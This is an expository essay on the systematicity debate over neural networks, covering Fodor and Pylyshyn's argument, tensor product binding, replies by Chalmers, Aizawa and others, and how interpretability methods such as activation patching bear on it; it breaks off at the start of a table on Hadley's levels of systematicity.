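# Circuit evidence and the systematicity debate about neural networks

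## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument and the tools for looking inside a network

The systematicity debate is a dispute in philosophy and cognitive science over whether neural networks can explain a basic regularity of human thought. For example, a person who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The debate began in 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that this regularity follows naturally if the mind works on structured symbols, and that networks of simple weighted units leave it unexplained. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the debate later moved to the margins of cognitive science and returned with the success of deep learning. Researchers can now trace a trained network's circuits, the subsets of its components and connections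 that carry out an identifiable computation. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted more from a network than correct answers, and whether a circuit can settle the dispute depends on what else they wanted.

### Two kinds of architecture

A connectionist network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit sums the activity it receives and changes its state in response, and learning adjusts the weights. Transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, are much larger but share this basic design.

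Connectionists and their critics agreed that minds have internal states that stand for things in the world, but disagreed about how those states relate to one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that in the connectionist models of the 1980s, the only basic relation between states is that one can excite or inhibit another. A classical architecture adds structural relations, most importantly the relation of part to whole.

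An architecture is classical if it meets two conditions. First, its complex representations have constituents, which are parts that have their own meanings and are present whenever the whole is. The meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of these parts and how they are arranged. Second, its processes are sensitive to this structure. For example, a classical system might turn any representation of the form "P and Q" into P, whether P is a single letter or a long nested formula, because the operation applies to the form.

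Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two toy machines that both infer A from "A and B". In the first, a node labeled "A&B" excites a node labeled "A". The second has a tape, and it writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there. The expression on the tape literally contains an A, but the node labeled "A&B" does not. Relabeling every node would not change how the network runs, because the labels are only part of the diagram and have no causal effect. The same caution applies to the labels people put on parts of a trained network today.

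Fodor and Pylyshyn took the physical side of the theory just as literally. The symbols must correspond to real physical structures in the system, and those structures must cause its behaviour. A system that contains symbolic expressions but runs without regard to their structure isn't classical. But a classical system does not have to store explicit rules, run one step at a time or have a central executive. A representation also doesn't gain constituents merely because many units jointly encode it, since the individual units need not mean anything.

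### Four properties of thought

The case for classical architecture rests on four features of thinking, which Fodor and Pylyshyn regarded as closely connected.

Productivity is the capacity to form indefinitely many thoughts with finite means. By 1988 it was already a familiar argument for structured representations, and connectionists had answered it by denying that human thought is unbounded. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, the leading connectionists of the period, pointed out that people struggle to understand sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this reply weak, because many other recursive sentences are easy to follow. But they chose not to rely on productivity, because they wanted an argument that would work even if every mind could form only a limited number of thoughts.

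Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument relies on systematicity, the property that being able to think or understand one thing brings with it the ability to think structurally related things. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) states that if a person can understand aRb, where a and b are objects and R is a relation, that person can necessarily understand bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn's original paper mostly used "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", but the version with Mary has since become standard.

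Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book would lack systematicity. They could know how to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry stands alone. Vocabulary does work this way, since a person can know the word "cat" without ever having met "deciduous conifer". But native speakers understand sentences systematically, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that speakers' thoughts are systematic too. They called a mind with gaps like the phrase-book learner's "punctate", and made an explicit empirical bet that even animal minds are not like this. They supposed that nobody would find an animal that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse.

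Compositionality is the principle that a word or other constituent makes roughly the same contribution to meaning wherever it occurs. Without it, understanding one sentence would be little help in understanding another with the same parts. Knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket", for example, doesn't help someone understand the idiom "kicked the bucket", because neither word keeps its usual meaning there. "John", "loves" and "Mary" keep their meanings in both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so the two thoughts are related in content as well as in form.

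Inferential coherence extends the idea to reasoning. People who can make one inference of a given logical type can usually make others of that type. For example, someone who can conclude P from "P and Q and R" can also conclude P from "P and Q". We do not meet people who can make this kind of inference with two conjuncts and with four but not with three.

### The argument and what it demands

Stripped to its steps, the argument runs as follows.

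1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind's architecture has to explain why punctate minds do not occur.
3. In a classical architecture the two thoughts consist of the same constituents in different positions, so a system with the means to form one has the means to form the other.
4. Connectionist architecture as such imposes no such link. A network may have a state for one thought and lack a state for the other.
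5. Connectionist architecture therefore does not explain systematicity, unless the network implements a classical system.
6. So the mind, at the level of thoughts and their contents, is not a connectionist network.

Premise 4 allows that networks can behave systematically. An engineer can wire a network that handles both sentences about John and Mary, but can just as easily wire one that handles only the first, and the theory does not rule out the second network. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise says that a network can be wired to produce either a systematic or a non-systematic set of representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn called connectionist architecture "utterly indifferent" between such possibilities, among which they included minds that simplify only the premises they acquired on a Tuesday.

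Fodor and Pylyshyn also anticipated that a connectionist might refuse to build any network with an aRb node unless it also had a bRa node, which would make every network systematic. They replied that this merely stipulates what needs explaining, and that the connectionist must still identify the mechanism by which nature produces only networks of the permitted kind. This is a fair reply to a designer who adds nodes in pairs by hand, but it has less obvious force against a training process that reliably yields systematic networks, because such a process might itself be the mechanism they asked for.

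A more serious proposal was to build roles into the features themselves. A network could encode "John loves Mary" as a set of active features, one for John-as-agent, one for loving and one for Mary-as-patient. Later work calls agent and patient "roles", and John and Mary their "fillers". The scheme fails when a thought contains two relations. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because nothing in the set records whether Mary is loved or hated. More specific features would fix that confusion, but Fodor and Pylyshyn estimated that the network would then need about as many basic features as a language has sentences. And if John-as-agent has no inner parts, it is no more related to John-as-patient than to any other feature, so the scheme doesn't explain why a mind with one should have the other. The scheme lacks variable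 binding, the ability to link a role to a filler temporarily so that either can change independently of the other. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky soon proposed a way for networks to do this with vectors.

Premise 3 is weaker than it first appears. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, defend the argument but concede that one can contrive a symbolic system with gaps. Its grammar might allow one name only in the first position of a relation and the others only in the remaining positions. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa drew a harsher conclusion from such cases. He argued that a system can have compositional representations without being systematic, so classical theories face the same problem as their rivals. Goodale and Mascarenhas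 treat systematicity as the default, because a grammar with gaps needs an extra restriction that somebody would have to justify. That seems right, but it makes the argument a comparison between two explanations rather than the proof that the 1988 paper sometimes made it seem.

### Why correct behaviour explains nothing by itself

Goodale and Mascarenhas use a very small language to show what is at issue. It has two names, a and b, one relation, R, and four possible sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. Suppose every mind in some population understands all four. Here are two systems that would produce this behaviour.

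| | Lookup table | Structured system |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Four separate entries, each with its meaning | Two names, one relation and a rule for combining them |
| Performance on the four sentences | Perfect | Perfect |
| Effect of removing the ability to form bRa | The other three entries still work | Requires an additional restriction on the rule |
| Reason why all four occur together | None | They are the four combinations that the rule permits |

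No test on the four sentences can distinguish the two columns. For so small a language, the table may even be the most efficient method, and a brain or a network could well contain one. But a table could just as easily have three entries as four, so if every mind in the population has all four, the table doesn't explain why. The explanation has to come from a description that mentions a, b and R.

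The philosopher Gareth Evans had earlier used a larger version, which Russin and colleagues describe, to ask how to tell which kind of system a speaker has. Evans's language has ten names and ten predicates, which form a hundred sentences. A speaker might know the meaning of each sentence as a separate fact, or might know twenty facts about words and a way of combining them. One could teach the speaker a sentence with a new name, Fz, and test whether the speaker then understands Gz and Hz without further teaching. Or one could examine the speaker's internal states for the structure itself. Linguists and psychologists have mostly had to rely on the behavioural test, as machine-learning researchers still often do. It is much more informative than retesting the original hundred sentences, but success doesn't show whether the internal states consist of reusable parts (representational systematicity)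 or whether something else produces the right answers (behavioural systematicity).

Direct inspection also has a limit. Suppose a researcher finds that one network has separate representations of a, b and R, and a mechanism that combines them. This explains how that network handles the four sentences, but not why minds of a given kind are always systematic, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted explained in 1988. Explaining that also requires knowing what in the architecture or the training makes the mechanism appear.

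### The implementation dilemma

Step 5 of the argument makes an exception for networks that implement a classical system. A network implements a symbolic algorithm when the network's causal steps realise the steps of the algorithm. Nobody in 1988 doubted that this was possible. Rumelhart and McClelland themselves noted that one can build any computing machine out of simple threshold units.

The exception turns the argument into a dilemma. A network either fails to explain systematicity and is inadequate as a theory of the mind, or explains it by implementing a classical system and is no alternative to the classical theory. The abstract of *Systematicity redux* states the challenge in almost these words. Russin and colleagues divide it slightly differently, into a prediction that networks will fail to match human behaviour and an objection that any network that does match it has "merely implemented"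 symbols. They acknowledge that the division is partly their own and that one could read the original as a single complaint about explanation. The choice of reading matters because a network that passes every behavioural test refutes the prediction but does not answer the complaint about explanation.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could treat a network's success as a kind of defeat for connectionism because they had in mind the way an ordinary computer works. At a low level, a VAX machine of the 1980s is a network of elements that pass excitation to one another and switch state at a threshold, with activity almost everywhere at once. At the level where it handles data, it runs programs on symbols, and a person who wanted to understand the program would learn little from the switching. They compared this with geology, where a researcher who models molecules does not claim to have done away with rocks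 and rivers. If networks relate to thought as molecules relate to rocks, then the networks' internal states are "irrelevant for psychological theory", a phrase of Fodor and Pylyshyn's quoted in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025).

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to connectionism on those terms. But they doubted that connectionists would accept the terms, because much of the movement's appeal was its promise to do away with symbols.

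The dilemma leaves some middle ground, which the 1988 paper considered and quickly dismissed. A network might have representations with real constituents but process them by association, with no operations that depend on their structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn saw this as a return to David Hume's picture of the mind and thought it hopeless as an account of reasoning. They added that there was no serious proposal at the time for putting constituents into networks. A network could also be structured in some tasks and associative in others, or follow a symbolic algorithm only approximately. It is far from clear whether such a system implements a classical one.

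The definition of a classical architecture gives researchers two things to look for inside a network: states that contain constituents, and evidence that those constituents, through their arrangement, cause the network's behavior.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in which researchers have looked for circuits are transformers. A transformer that processes language first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is an activation.

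The residual stream is the running vector at one token position. Each layer reads from it and adds its result, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information between layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different components can write to separate subspaces. What they write stays there until a later layer removes it. A single position can therefore carry several kinds of information at once, such as which name is there and what role it plays in the sentence.

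Multilayer perceptrons and attention heads do the adding. Multilayer perceptrons work on each position separately. Attention heads move information between token positions, and in a typical language model a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. Each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. Russin and colleagues give the example of a verb whose query amounts to a search for its direct object. If the key at "John" matches that query well, the head sends the value at "John", which carries the content, to the verb's position.

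A formula shows why this arrangement matters for systematicity. Leaving out some technical details, the output of a head at position i is

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W · x(j)

where x(j) is the residual stream at position j. The number A(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j; the head calculates it from the queries and keys, and the shares for each i add up to one. The matrix W determines what the head takes from a position and how it writes the result, and it is the same for every position. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the choice of which tokens to read is entirely separable from what the head copies.

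So a head could in principle select a position by its role in the sentence and copy whichever name is there, John or Mary. That would be a promising candidate for a structure-sensitive process. But a head could equally select positions by the particular names in them, or by their distance from the end of the text. Training, not the designers, determines what goes into the queries, keys and values, and nothing in the formula makes the systematic outcome more likely. The charge that networks are indifferent to systematicity therefore applies to the transformer's basic design much as it did to the networks of 1988, and experiments are needed to find out what a given model has learned.

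### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest experiment is ablation, in which a researcher removes or neutralises a component and checks whether the behaviour persists. The researcher can replace the component's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero is not a special activation value. Both methods are imprecise, because an activation may carry information about the language of the text, the topic and the grammar at once, and removing it damages any task that needs any of these.

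Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, replaces an activation with its value from another input. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that lets non-experts run such experiments, illustrates it with two landmarks. Given a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, a language model predicts "Paris", and given "The Colosseum is in the city of", it predicts "Rome". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves the activation at the token "Tower" in layer 20, then runs the Colosseum prompt again and overwrites one activation in that layer with the saved one. The model now predicts "Paris", even though the input is still the Colosseum prompt.

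The patched activation was therefore sufficient, in that context, to produce the other answer. The result does not show whether the activation encodes the landmark, the city or something looser such as Frenchness, or how later layers use it. Researchers narrow down such questions by changing what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model represents the language, because the landmark stays the same.

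This control over what varies makes patching useful for questions about roles and fillers. Heimersheim and Nanda use a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should supply "Mary". Replacing the names while keeping the grammar fixed shows where the model represents them. Making Mary the giver leaves the opening clause unchanged but changes who receives the milk, so it traces something closer to the role.

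The direction of the patch also matters. Copying activations from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. If a behaviour needs two components together, restoring only one achieves nothing, and if either component is enough, disrupting only one does no harm. Some transformers have "backup" heads that become active only when a researcher disables the head that normally performs the task, so ablation can make an important component look minor. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

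Heimersheim and Nanda also warn against generalising a patching result beyond the set of prompts that produced it. This limits what patching can show about the claim that whoever can think one thought can think all its structural relatives. A mechanism that swaps John and Mary correctly in a few hundred similar sentences might still depend on those names, that verb or that word order, and only further interventions on different sentences could rule this out.

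## Theoretical replies and networks built to carry structure

Connectionists answered Fodor and Pylyshyn with mathematics and small networks decades before researchers used patching to study transformers. Much of this work addressed variable binding, because a network that only adds its patterns for John, loving and Mary keeps no record of who loves whom.

### Binding by multiplication

Paul Smolensky's solution was the tensor product representation. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems*, set it out in full, in work that began as a response to the 1988 paper. The method treats a structure as a set of role and filler pairs. It gives every role and every filler its own vector, multiplies the two vectors in each pair, and adds up the results:

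T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Here f is a filler vector, r is a role vector, and ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. For example, two vectors of two numbers each give a two-by-two matrix. In a network, each cell of the matrix is the activity of one unit.

Suppose that John is (1, 2), Mary is (4, 1), agent is (1, 1) and patient is (1, −1). The numbers are arbitrary, except that the two role vectors are at right angles to keep the arithmetic simple. The example leaves out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. Adding the two names gives (5, 3) for both sentences. The table shows the result when the network binds each name to its role before adding them, with each matrix written row by row.

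| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| Agent binding | John ⊗ agent: (1, 1), (2, 2) | Mary ⊗ agent: (4, 4), (1, 1) |
| Patient binding | Mary ⊗ patient: (4, −4), (1, −1) | John ⊗ patient: (1, −1), (2, −2) |
| Sum | (5, −3), (3, 1) | (5, 3), (3, −1) |
| Sum times agent, divided by 2 | (1, 2), which is John | (4, 1), which is Mary |
| Sum times patient, divided by 2 | (4, 1), which is Mary | (1, 2), which is John |

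The two sums differ, so the network can tell the sentences apart. With these vectors, the first column of each sum is (5, 3), which depends only on who is involved. The second column has opposite signs in the two sentences and encodes who loves whom.

The last two rows of the table show unbinding, the step that recovers a filler. To find the agent, the network multiplies the matrix by the agent vector. The patient's contribution is zero because the two role vectors are at right angles, so the result is the vector for John multiplied by 2, the squared length of the role vector. The same multiplication would recover any other name in that role.

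Smolensky proved that exact recovery is possible even when the role vectors are not at right angles, as long as they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If patient were (1, 0), for example, multiplying by the agent vector and halving would give (3, 2.5), which is John plus half of Mary and is closer to Mary's vector than to John's. Multiplying by (0, 1) instead would remove Mary and return John exactly.

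Exact recovery limits the number of roles to N, because a space of N dimensions has room for only N independent vectors. Beyond that, fillers begin to leak into one another's roles. Smolensky calculated how many bindings a network can hold before the expected leakage is as large as the right answer. With randomly chosen role vectors, this number grows with the square root of N. A memory with separate slots, by contrast, is perfect until the slots run out and then has to leave something out.

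This scheme directly answers one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 objections, that a feature for John-as-agent has no inner parts and so has no special relation to John-as-patient. In a tensor product, both bindings have the vector for John as a factor. The scheme can also represent thoughts that contain two relations, because the pattern for a whole clause can be a filler. For example, a network can bind "John loves Mary" to the role of first conjunct and "Bill hates Sally" to that of second. However, each level of nesting multiplies the number of units needed.

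Smolensky thought that a network which merely implemented a symbol system might run faster and survive more damage than other symbol systems, but would be just as brittle. He wanted instead to keep symbolic descriptions of the information in a network while leaving the processing to many soft constraints acting at once. Fodor denied that such a position was possible.

### Fodor and McLaughlin's two tests

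Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. They first objected that the components of a tensor product are not physically present in the network. A classical system that stores "John loves Mary" must also store "John", so the name can have effects whenever the sentence is present. A network that holds the tensor product for the same sentence has four units with activities of 5, −3, 3 and 1. John's vector is not among its rows or columns, and the network is not in the state John ⊗ agent, as it would be if it held that binding alone. Fodor and McLaughlin called such components "imaginary" and argued that, because they are absent, they cannot cause what the network does next. Only the four activities can.

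The arithmetic makes this complaint harder to dismiss. The same matrix is also the sum of (5, 3) bound to a role (1, 0) and (−3, 1) bound to a role (0, 1). Infinitely many other pairs of bindings add up to it too, so the four numbers alone don't single out the decomposition involving John and Mary.

A reviewer for the journal had suggested that Smolensky could solve the problem by adding machinery that extracts the parts, or that responds to them without extracting them. Fodor and McLaughlin replied with their second complaint, which the philosopher David Chalmers quotes at length in *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993). Such machinery would show that a systematic network is possible, but they wanted to know "how it could be a law that cognitive capacities are systematic". As in 1988, the objection was that an engineer could just as easily tie the ability to represent aRb to the ability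 to represent the unrelated zSq or, in their example, the last of the Mohicans.

Any proposed explanation of systematicity must therefore pass two tests. First, the parts of a representation must actually be present and have causal effects. Second, systematicity must follow from the theory, so that a mind of the kind it describes could not normally lack it. A network with hand-wired slots for agent and patient would pass the first test but fail the second.

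Smolensky's side has a good answer on causal parts. A microphone combines the sound of two instruments into one signal, and mathematicians can split that signal up in many ways, but a filter tuned to one instrument's note still responds to that instrument. A later part of the network that multiplies the matrix by the agent vector acts as such a filter. Replacing John with another name in the agent role changes the result, while replacing the patient does not. Activation patching measures this kind of causal dependence. Someone could still insist that John's vector isn't "there", but the disagreement is then largely about the word. The same answer applies to today's transformers because the residual stream is also a sum, although each head's output does exist as a separate vector before the model adds it in.

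The tensor product meets the necessity requirement much less well. Networks can use it to represent structure, but nothing in connectionist theory requires them to.

### Structure without separate parts

The philosopher Tim van Gelder questioned whether compositional representations need to contain their parts. He called the classical kind "concatenative" because it represents a whole by stringing together representations of its parts. He called a representation functionally compositional if general and reliable procedures can build it from its parts and recover the parts from it, whether or not it contains them.

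Gödel numbering, a device from mathematical logic, is functionally compositional. In a simple example, 1 stands for John, 2 for loves and 3 for Mary, and the three positions in a sentence are assigned the primes 2, 3 and 5. "John loves Mary" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³, or 2,250, and "Mary loves John" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹, or 360. Factorising either number recovers every word and its position, although no digit of 360 stands for John. Tensor products are functionally compositional in the same sense.

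The best answer to van Gelder is that a network can't necessarily use a part just because the part can be recovered. If a network has to decode a representation before using it, the structure-sensitive processing operates on the decoded parts, and the coded form only stores them. Chalmers accepts this point and agrees that such a network would in essence implement classical symbol processing. The dispute is therefore about whether a network can operate on the coded form directly.

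For the tensor products in the table, flipping the signs in the second column of the matrix for "John loves Mary" produces the matrix for "Mary loves John". The same flip exchanges agent and patient for any two names, without the network identifying either name.

Chalmers showed that a network can learn a structure-sensitive operation on compressed codes. He used a recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), a network designed by Jordan Pollack that compresses a tree-shaped structure into a short vector and can unpack it again. With five possible words for each of three slots, he had 125 active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and 125 passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John". The RAAM learned to compress each of the 250 sentences into a pattern over 13 units. Chalmers then trained a second network on 75 pairs to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its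 passive. He tested it on the 50 held-out active sentences, and all 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive. Converting passives to actives worked equally well.

A table of memorised pairs could not have done this, so the second network was sensitive to structure that its inputs did not display as separate parts. Chalmers also concluded that the network did not in any sense implement a classical algorithm. The evidence for that is weaker because the results cover only the network's inputs and outputs, and its 13 hidden units might have separated the words and put them back together.

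The test was also easy. The RAAM had already learned to encode all 250 sentences, and 75 randomly chosen pairs would almost certainly have shown the second network every word in every position. Chalmers did not offer it as a model of learning, since people can form a passive without first hearing more than half of all possible sentences.

### The charge that the 1988 argument proves too much

Chalmers also found a logical flaw in the original argument. Everyone agreed that a network can implement a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that a Turing machine can handle compositional meanings. On Chalmers's reading, Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that networks with one unit per concept cannot handle compositional meanings, asserted that spreading each concept over many units makes no difference, and concluded that no network can handle them. They made no exception for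 networks that implement classical systems, so if the argument worked, it would rule those out too. The argument must therefore be wrong somewhere.

Chalmers compares this to a scientist who claims to have proved that life could not have arisen on any planet. When reminded that life arose on Earth, she replies that her proof still holds for every other planet. But her proof made no exception for Earth, and revising it to allow life there might also allow life on other planets.

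According to Chalmers, the mistake is to claim that distributing a concept over many units makes no difference. If each concept has one fixed unit, the only way to combine concepts is to switch on several units at once, and the result has no order. A distributed pattern can change with the concept's position, much as the same symbol can appear in different squares of a Turing machine's tape. In the table, for example, John contributes (1, 1), (2, 2) as agent and (1, −1), (2, −2) as patient.

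Fodor and Pylyshyn's best defence is that their argument was about explanation. A network that runs a Turing machine is systematic because of the program it runs, so the classical theory still explains its systematicity and the exemption is not arbitrary. Chalmers considers a related reading, on which only systems with classical constituents can have compositional meanings, and objects that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. He is right about that premise, and his objection succeeds against the claim that non-classical networks cannot represent structure, but the systematicity of minds still needs explaining. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* agrees that the 1988 argument fails, but maintains that its conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers.

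Chalmers thought that Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for a law rested on the wrong comparison. A human brain with slightly different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody infers that human systematicity is an accident. He asked instead whether the system would still have become systematic if it had developed under different conditions. A connectionist therefore needs to identify a property that guarantees systematicity in any network that has it, and to explain why networks reliably develop that property from a range of starting points and environments. Chalmers believed that connectionists already had the first part in 1993 but not the second, because psychologists understood development poorly.

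This version of the necessity test is more useful than the original because researchers can investigate it by training the same kind of network many times under different conditions and seeing how often the property appears.

Chalmers added that connectionism could survive even if its account of compositionality turned out to be an implementation of the classical one, because networks might still explain perception, memory, motor control and much else in a non-classical way. That is true, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about thought and reasoning, and a connectionist who accepted a classical account of those would have conceded most of what they wanted.

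### Applying the same standard to classical systems

By 1994 connectionists had produced many models that they or others thought met the challenge. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *On being systematically connectionist*, knew of no major supporter of the classical view who had conceded in print that any of them did. Kenneth Aizawa attributed this to the models showing how systematicity is possible, when the challenge was to show why it is necessary. Phillips (2007), reviewing Aizawa's book *The Systematicity Arguments*, describes how Aizawa made this requirement a general standard and applied it to both sides.

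The standard comes from the history of astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun. Ptolemy, who placed the Earth at the centre, could account for this only by locking the two planets' circles to the Sun's motion, though the rest of his theory would have worked just as well without the lock. In Copernicus's system the two planets orbit the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so they can never appear opposite it, and the theory needs no extra assumption. Suppose a connectionist says that minds are networks with some special property P, and that all networks with P are systematic. As *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* recounts, Aizawa thought that P is like Ptolemy's lock, because it gets the facts right but connectionism itself gives no reason to expect minds to have it.

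Classical compositionality does not guarantee systematicity. A grammar that allows either name in both positions yields both sentences about John and Mary, but a compositional system can have a more restrictive grammar. Aizawa described a Turing machine that has symbols for John, Mary and Jane and can write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the three reversed sentences. Its symbols keep their meanings wherever they occur, and the meaning of each sentence depends on its parts and their arrangement, so the machine is fully compositional but not systematic. Adding recursion, the ability to build sentences inside sentences, does not help. A recursive grammar might guarantee that anything able to represent a sentence can also represent its negation, but not that anything able to represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John".

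Goodale and Mascarenhas's reply, that a grammar without gaps is the default, has some force against Aizawa's machine. But "default" then means that minds tend to have simple grammars, and a theory of learning or evolution would have to explain why. Chalmers said connectionists must provide a similar explanation. Neither architecture passes the necessity test without an account of how minds come to be as they are. Matthews (1997), in *Can Connectionists Explain Systematicity*, criticized both sides equally severely. He called the classical explanation little more than a promissory note and judged that a later proposal by Smolensky also failed.

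Phillips wonders whether the standard itself is wrong, since an example from planetary motion may not suit cognitive science. Scientists also explain some things, such as why water freezes, by their substructure. A circuit traced inside a network would provide this kind of explanation.

### How systematic are people?

Both tests assume that human thought is systematic. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, doubts this, and starts with language because it is easier to observe than thought. If language is systematic in the usual sense, words of the same grammatical category should be interchangeable. But English speakers say "John put his gear down" and not "John stowed his gear down", even though both verbs take an object. They say "Alice showed Martha the book" but not "Alice described Martha the book". Johnson finds similar gaps among nouns, adjectives and quantifiers,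 and even between "each" and "every".

Johnson objects to the reply that these words must belong to different, finer categories. If any difference in behaviour were enough to put two words in separate categories, Johnson argues, language would be systematic by definition and there would be nothing left to explain.

Such fine categories would also hide real patterns. "Mary boiled the meat" has the counterpart "the meat boiled", and "Mary ate the meat" has the counterpart "Mary ate". "Cook" allows both patterns. Linguists explain this by placing "cook" in two overlapping classes of verb. Three separate classes would not explain why "cook" behaves partly like "boil" and partly like "eat".

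Suppose a network trained on English accepts "John loves Sue" and rejects "Sue loves John". Johnson argues that the network has failed to learn English but may have learned a perfectly systematic language in which "John" and "Sue" belong to different categories. On this view, connectionists have to explain how anyone learns English, and systematicity is not a separate problem for them.

Johnson argues that the case for the systematicity of thought rests on intuition and an analogy with language, and trusts neither. Johnson disputes one supposed example of it, that anyone who can imagine two objects in a scene can also imagine them with their places exchanged. He can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere, but not the large sphere inside the small box.

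A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can point out that readers know at once what "Alice described Martha the book" is meant to say, so the gap seems to be in English and not in what English speakers can think. Johnson replies that the mind's system of representation could also have gaps, which is possible, but he offers no example. None of his cases applies to swapping John and Mary around the verb "loves". Systematicity therefore still needs explaining, although it is narrower and less like an exceptionless law than the 1988 paper suggested. Researchers who test a network for systematicity also need to say beforehand which items they count as the same kind. Otherwise, they can reinterpret any failure as a difference in categories.

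### Transformers that run symbolic programs

Smolensky returned to the problem thirty-four years after the tensor product paper, this time using transformers. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) wrote symbolic programs and built compilers that translate them directly into a transformer's weights, so the resulting network needs no training.

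The programs perform a form of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from an example in its input without any change to its weights. In one case, the example pairs "the program was translated by a compiler" with "translated (a compiler, the program)". The next sentence in the input is "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", and the correct continuation is "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". Smolensky and colleagues also use random strings of meaningless symbols to show that this does not depend on knowing English. They would even want a model given "thrice x" paired with "x x" to turn "thrice a" into "a a", regardless of what "thrice" normally means.

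Each program is a production system, a list of rules that share a workspace of variables. Each rule has a condition, which can only check whether certain variables have certain values, and an action, which can only write values into variables. The rules apply in order, and the sequence repeats until the program meets a stopping condition. A compiler translates the rules into instructions for an abstract machine that works with queries, keys and values. A further step turns those instructions into the weight matrices of a simplified transformer, which has only attention layers and makes discrete choices about where to attend. Smolensky and colleagues prove that their programming language is Turing-universal, meaning it can express any computation a Turing machine can perform.

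Smolensky and colleagues designed the network, so they know what each unit and connection contributes. It passes the test of causal parts because the values of the variables determine which rule acts next and what it writes. It also falls clearly on the second side of the implementation dilemma, which they do not see as a problem. If trained language models use the same mechanisms, Smolensky and colleagues would regard that as vindicating symbolic theory. It would also mean that symbol processing can arise by learning from data, which they say purely symbolic systems have yet to achieve.

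The compiled network shows that this kind of architecture can carry out abstract symbol manipulation, but people chose its weights. Smolensky and colleagues explicitly leave open how training gives language models such abilities and how those models exercise them. Training might never produce weights like these, or it might produce a collection of shortcuts that gives the same answers on most inputs. Universality doesn't help with the necessity test either, because a language that can express any computation can express Aizawa's machine, with all its gaps, as easily as a systematic one.

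The hand-built network does provide hypotheses precise enough to test on trained models, and the tensor product has become one too. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) fitted tensor products to the internal vectors of seven large language models that nobody had designed to use them, and found a close match. The fitted tensor products also predicted the vectors for new pairings of word and role. For example, after being fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, they still predicted the vectors for sentences in which it was. There would be no basis for that prediction if a model had a separate, unrelated feature for each pairing.

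## Behavioural tests of systematic generalisation

Most researchers have looked for structure in networks' behaviour, whereas McCoy and colleagues looked for it in the internal vectors of language models. In behavioural tests, researchers train a network on some sentences, test it on others, and treat success as evidence that the network can recombine familiar parts. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the test sentences differ from the training sentences.

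### Hadley's three levels

By the early 1990s several connectionists had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn with networks that could process new sentences. The computer scientist Robert Hadley asked how new those sentences were, and in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (1992) he distinguished three levels of systematicity.

| Level | Training sentences | Test sentence |
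|---|---|---|
| Weak | "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John", "Mary loves Jim" | "Mary loves John" |
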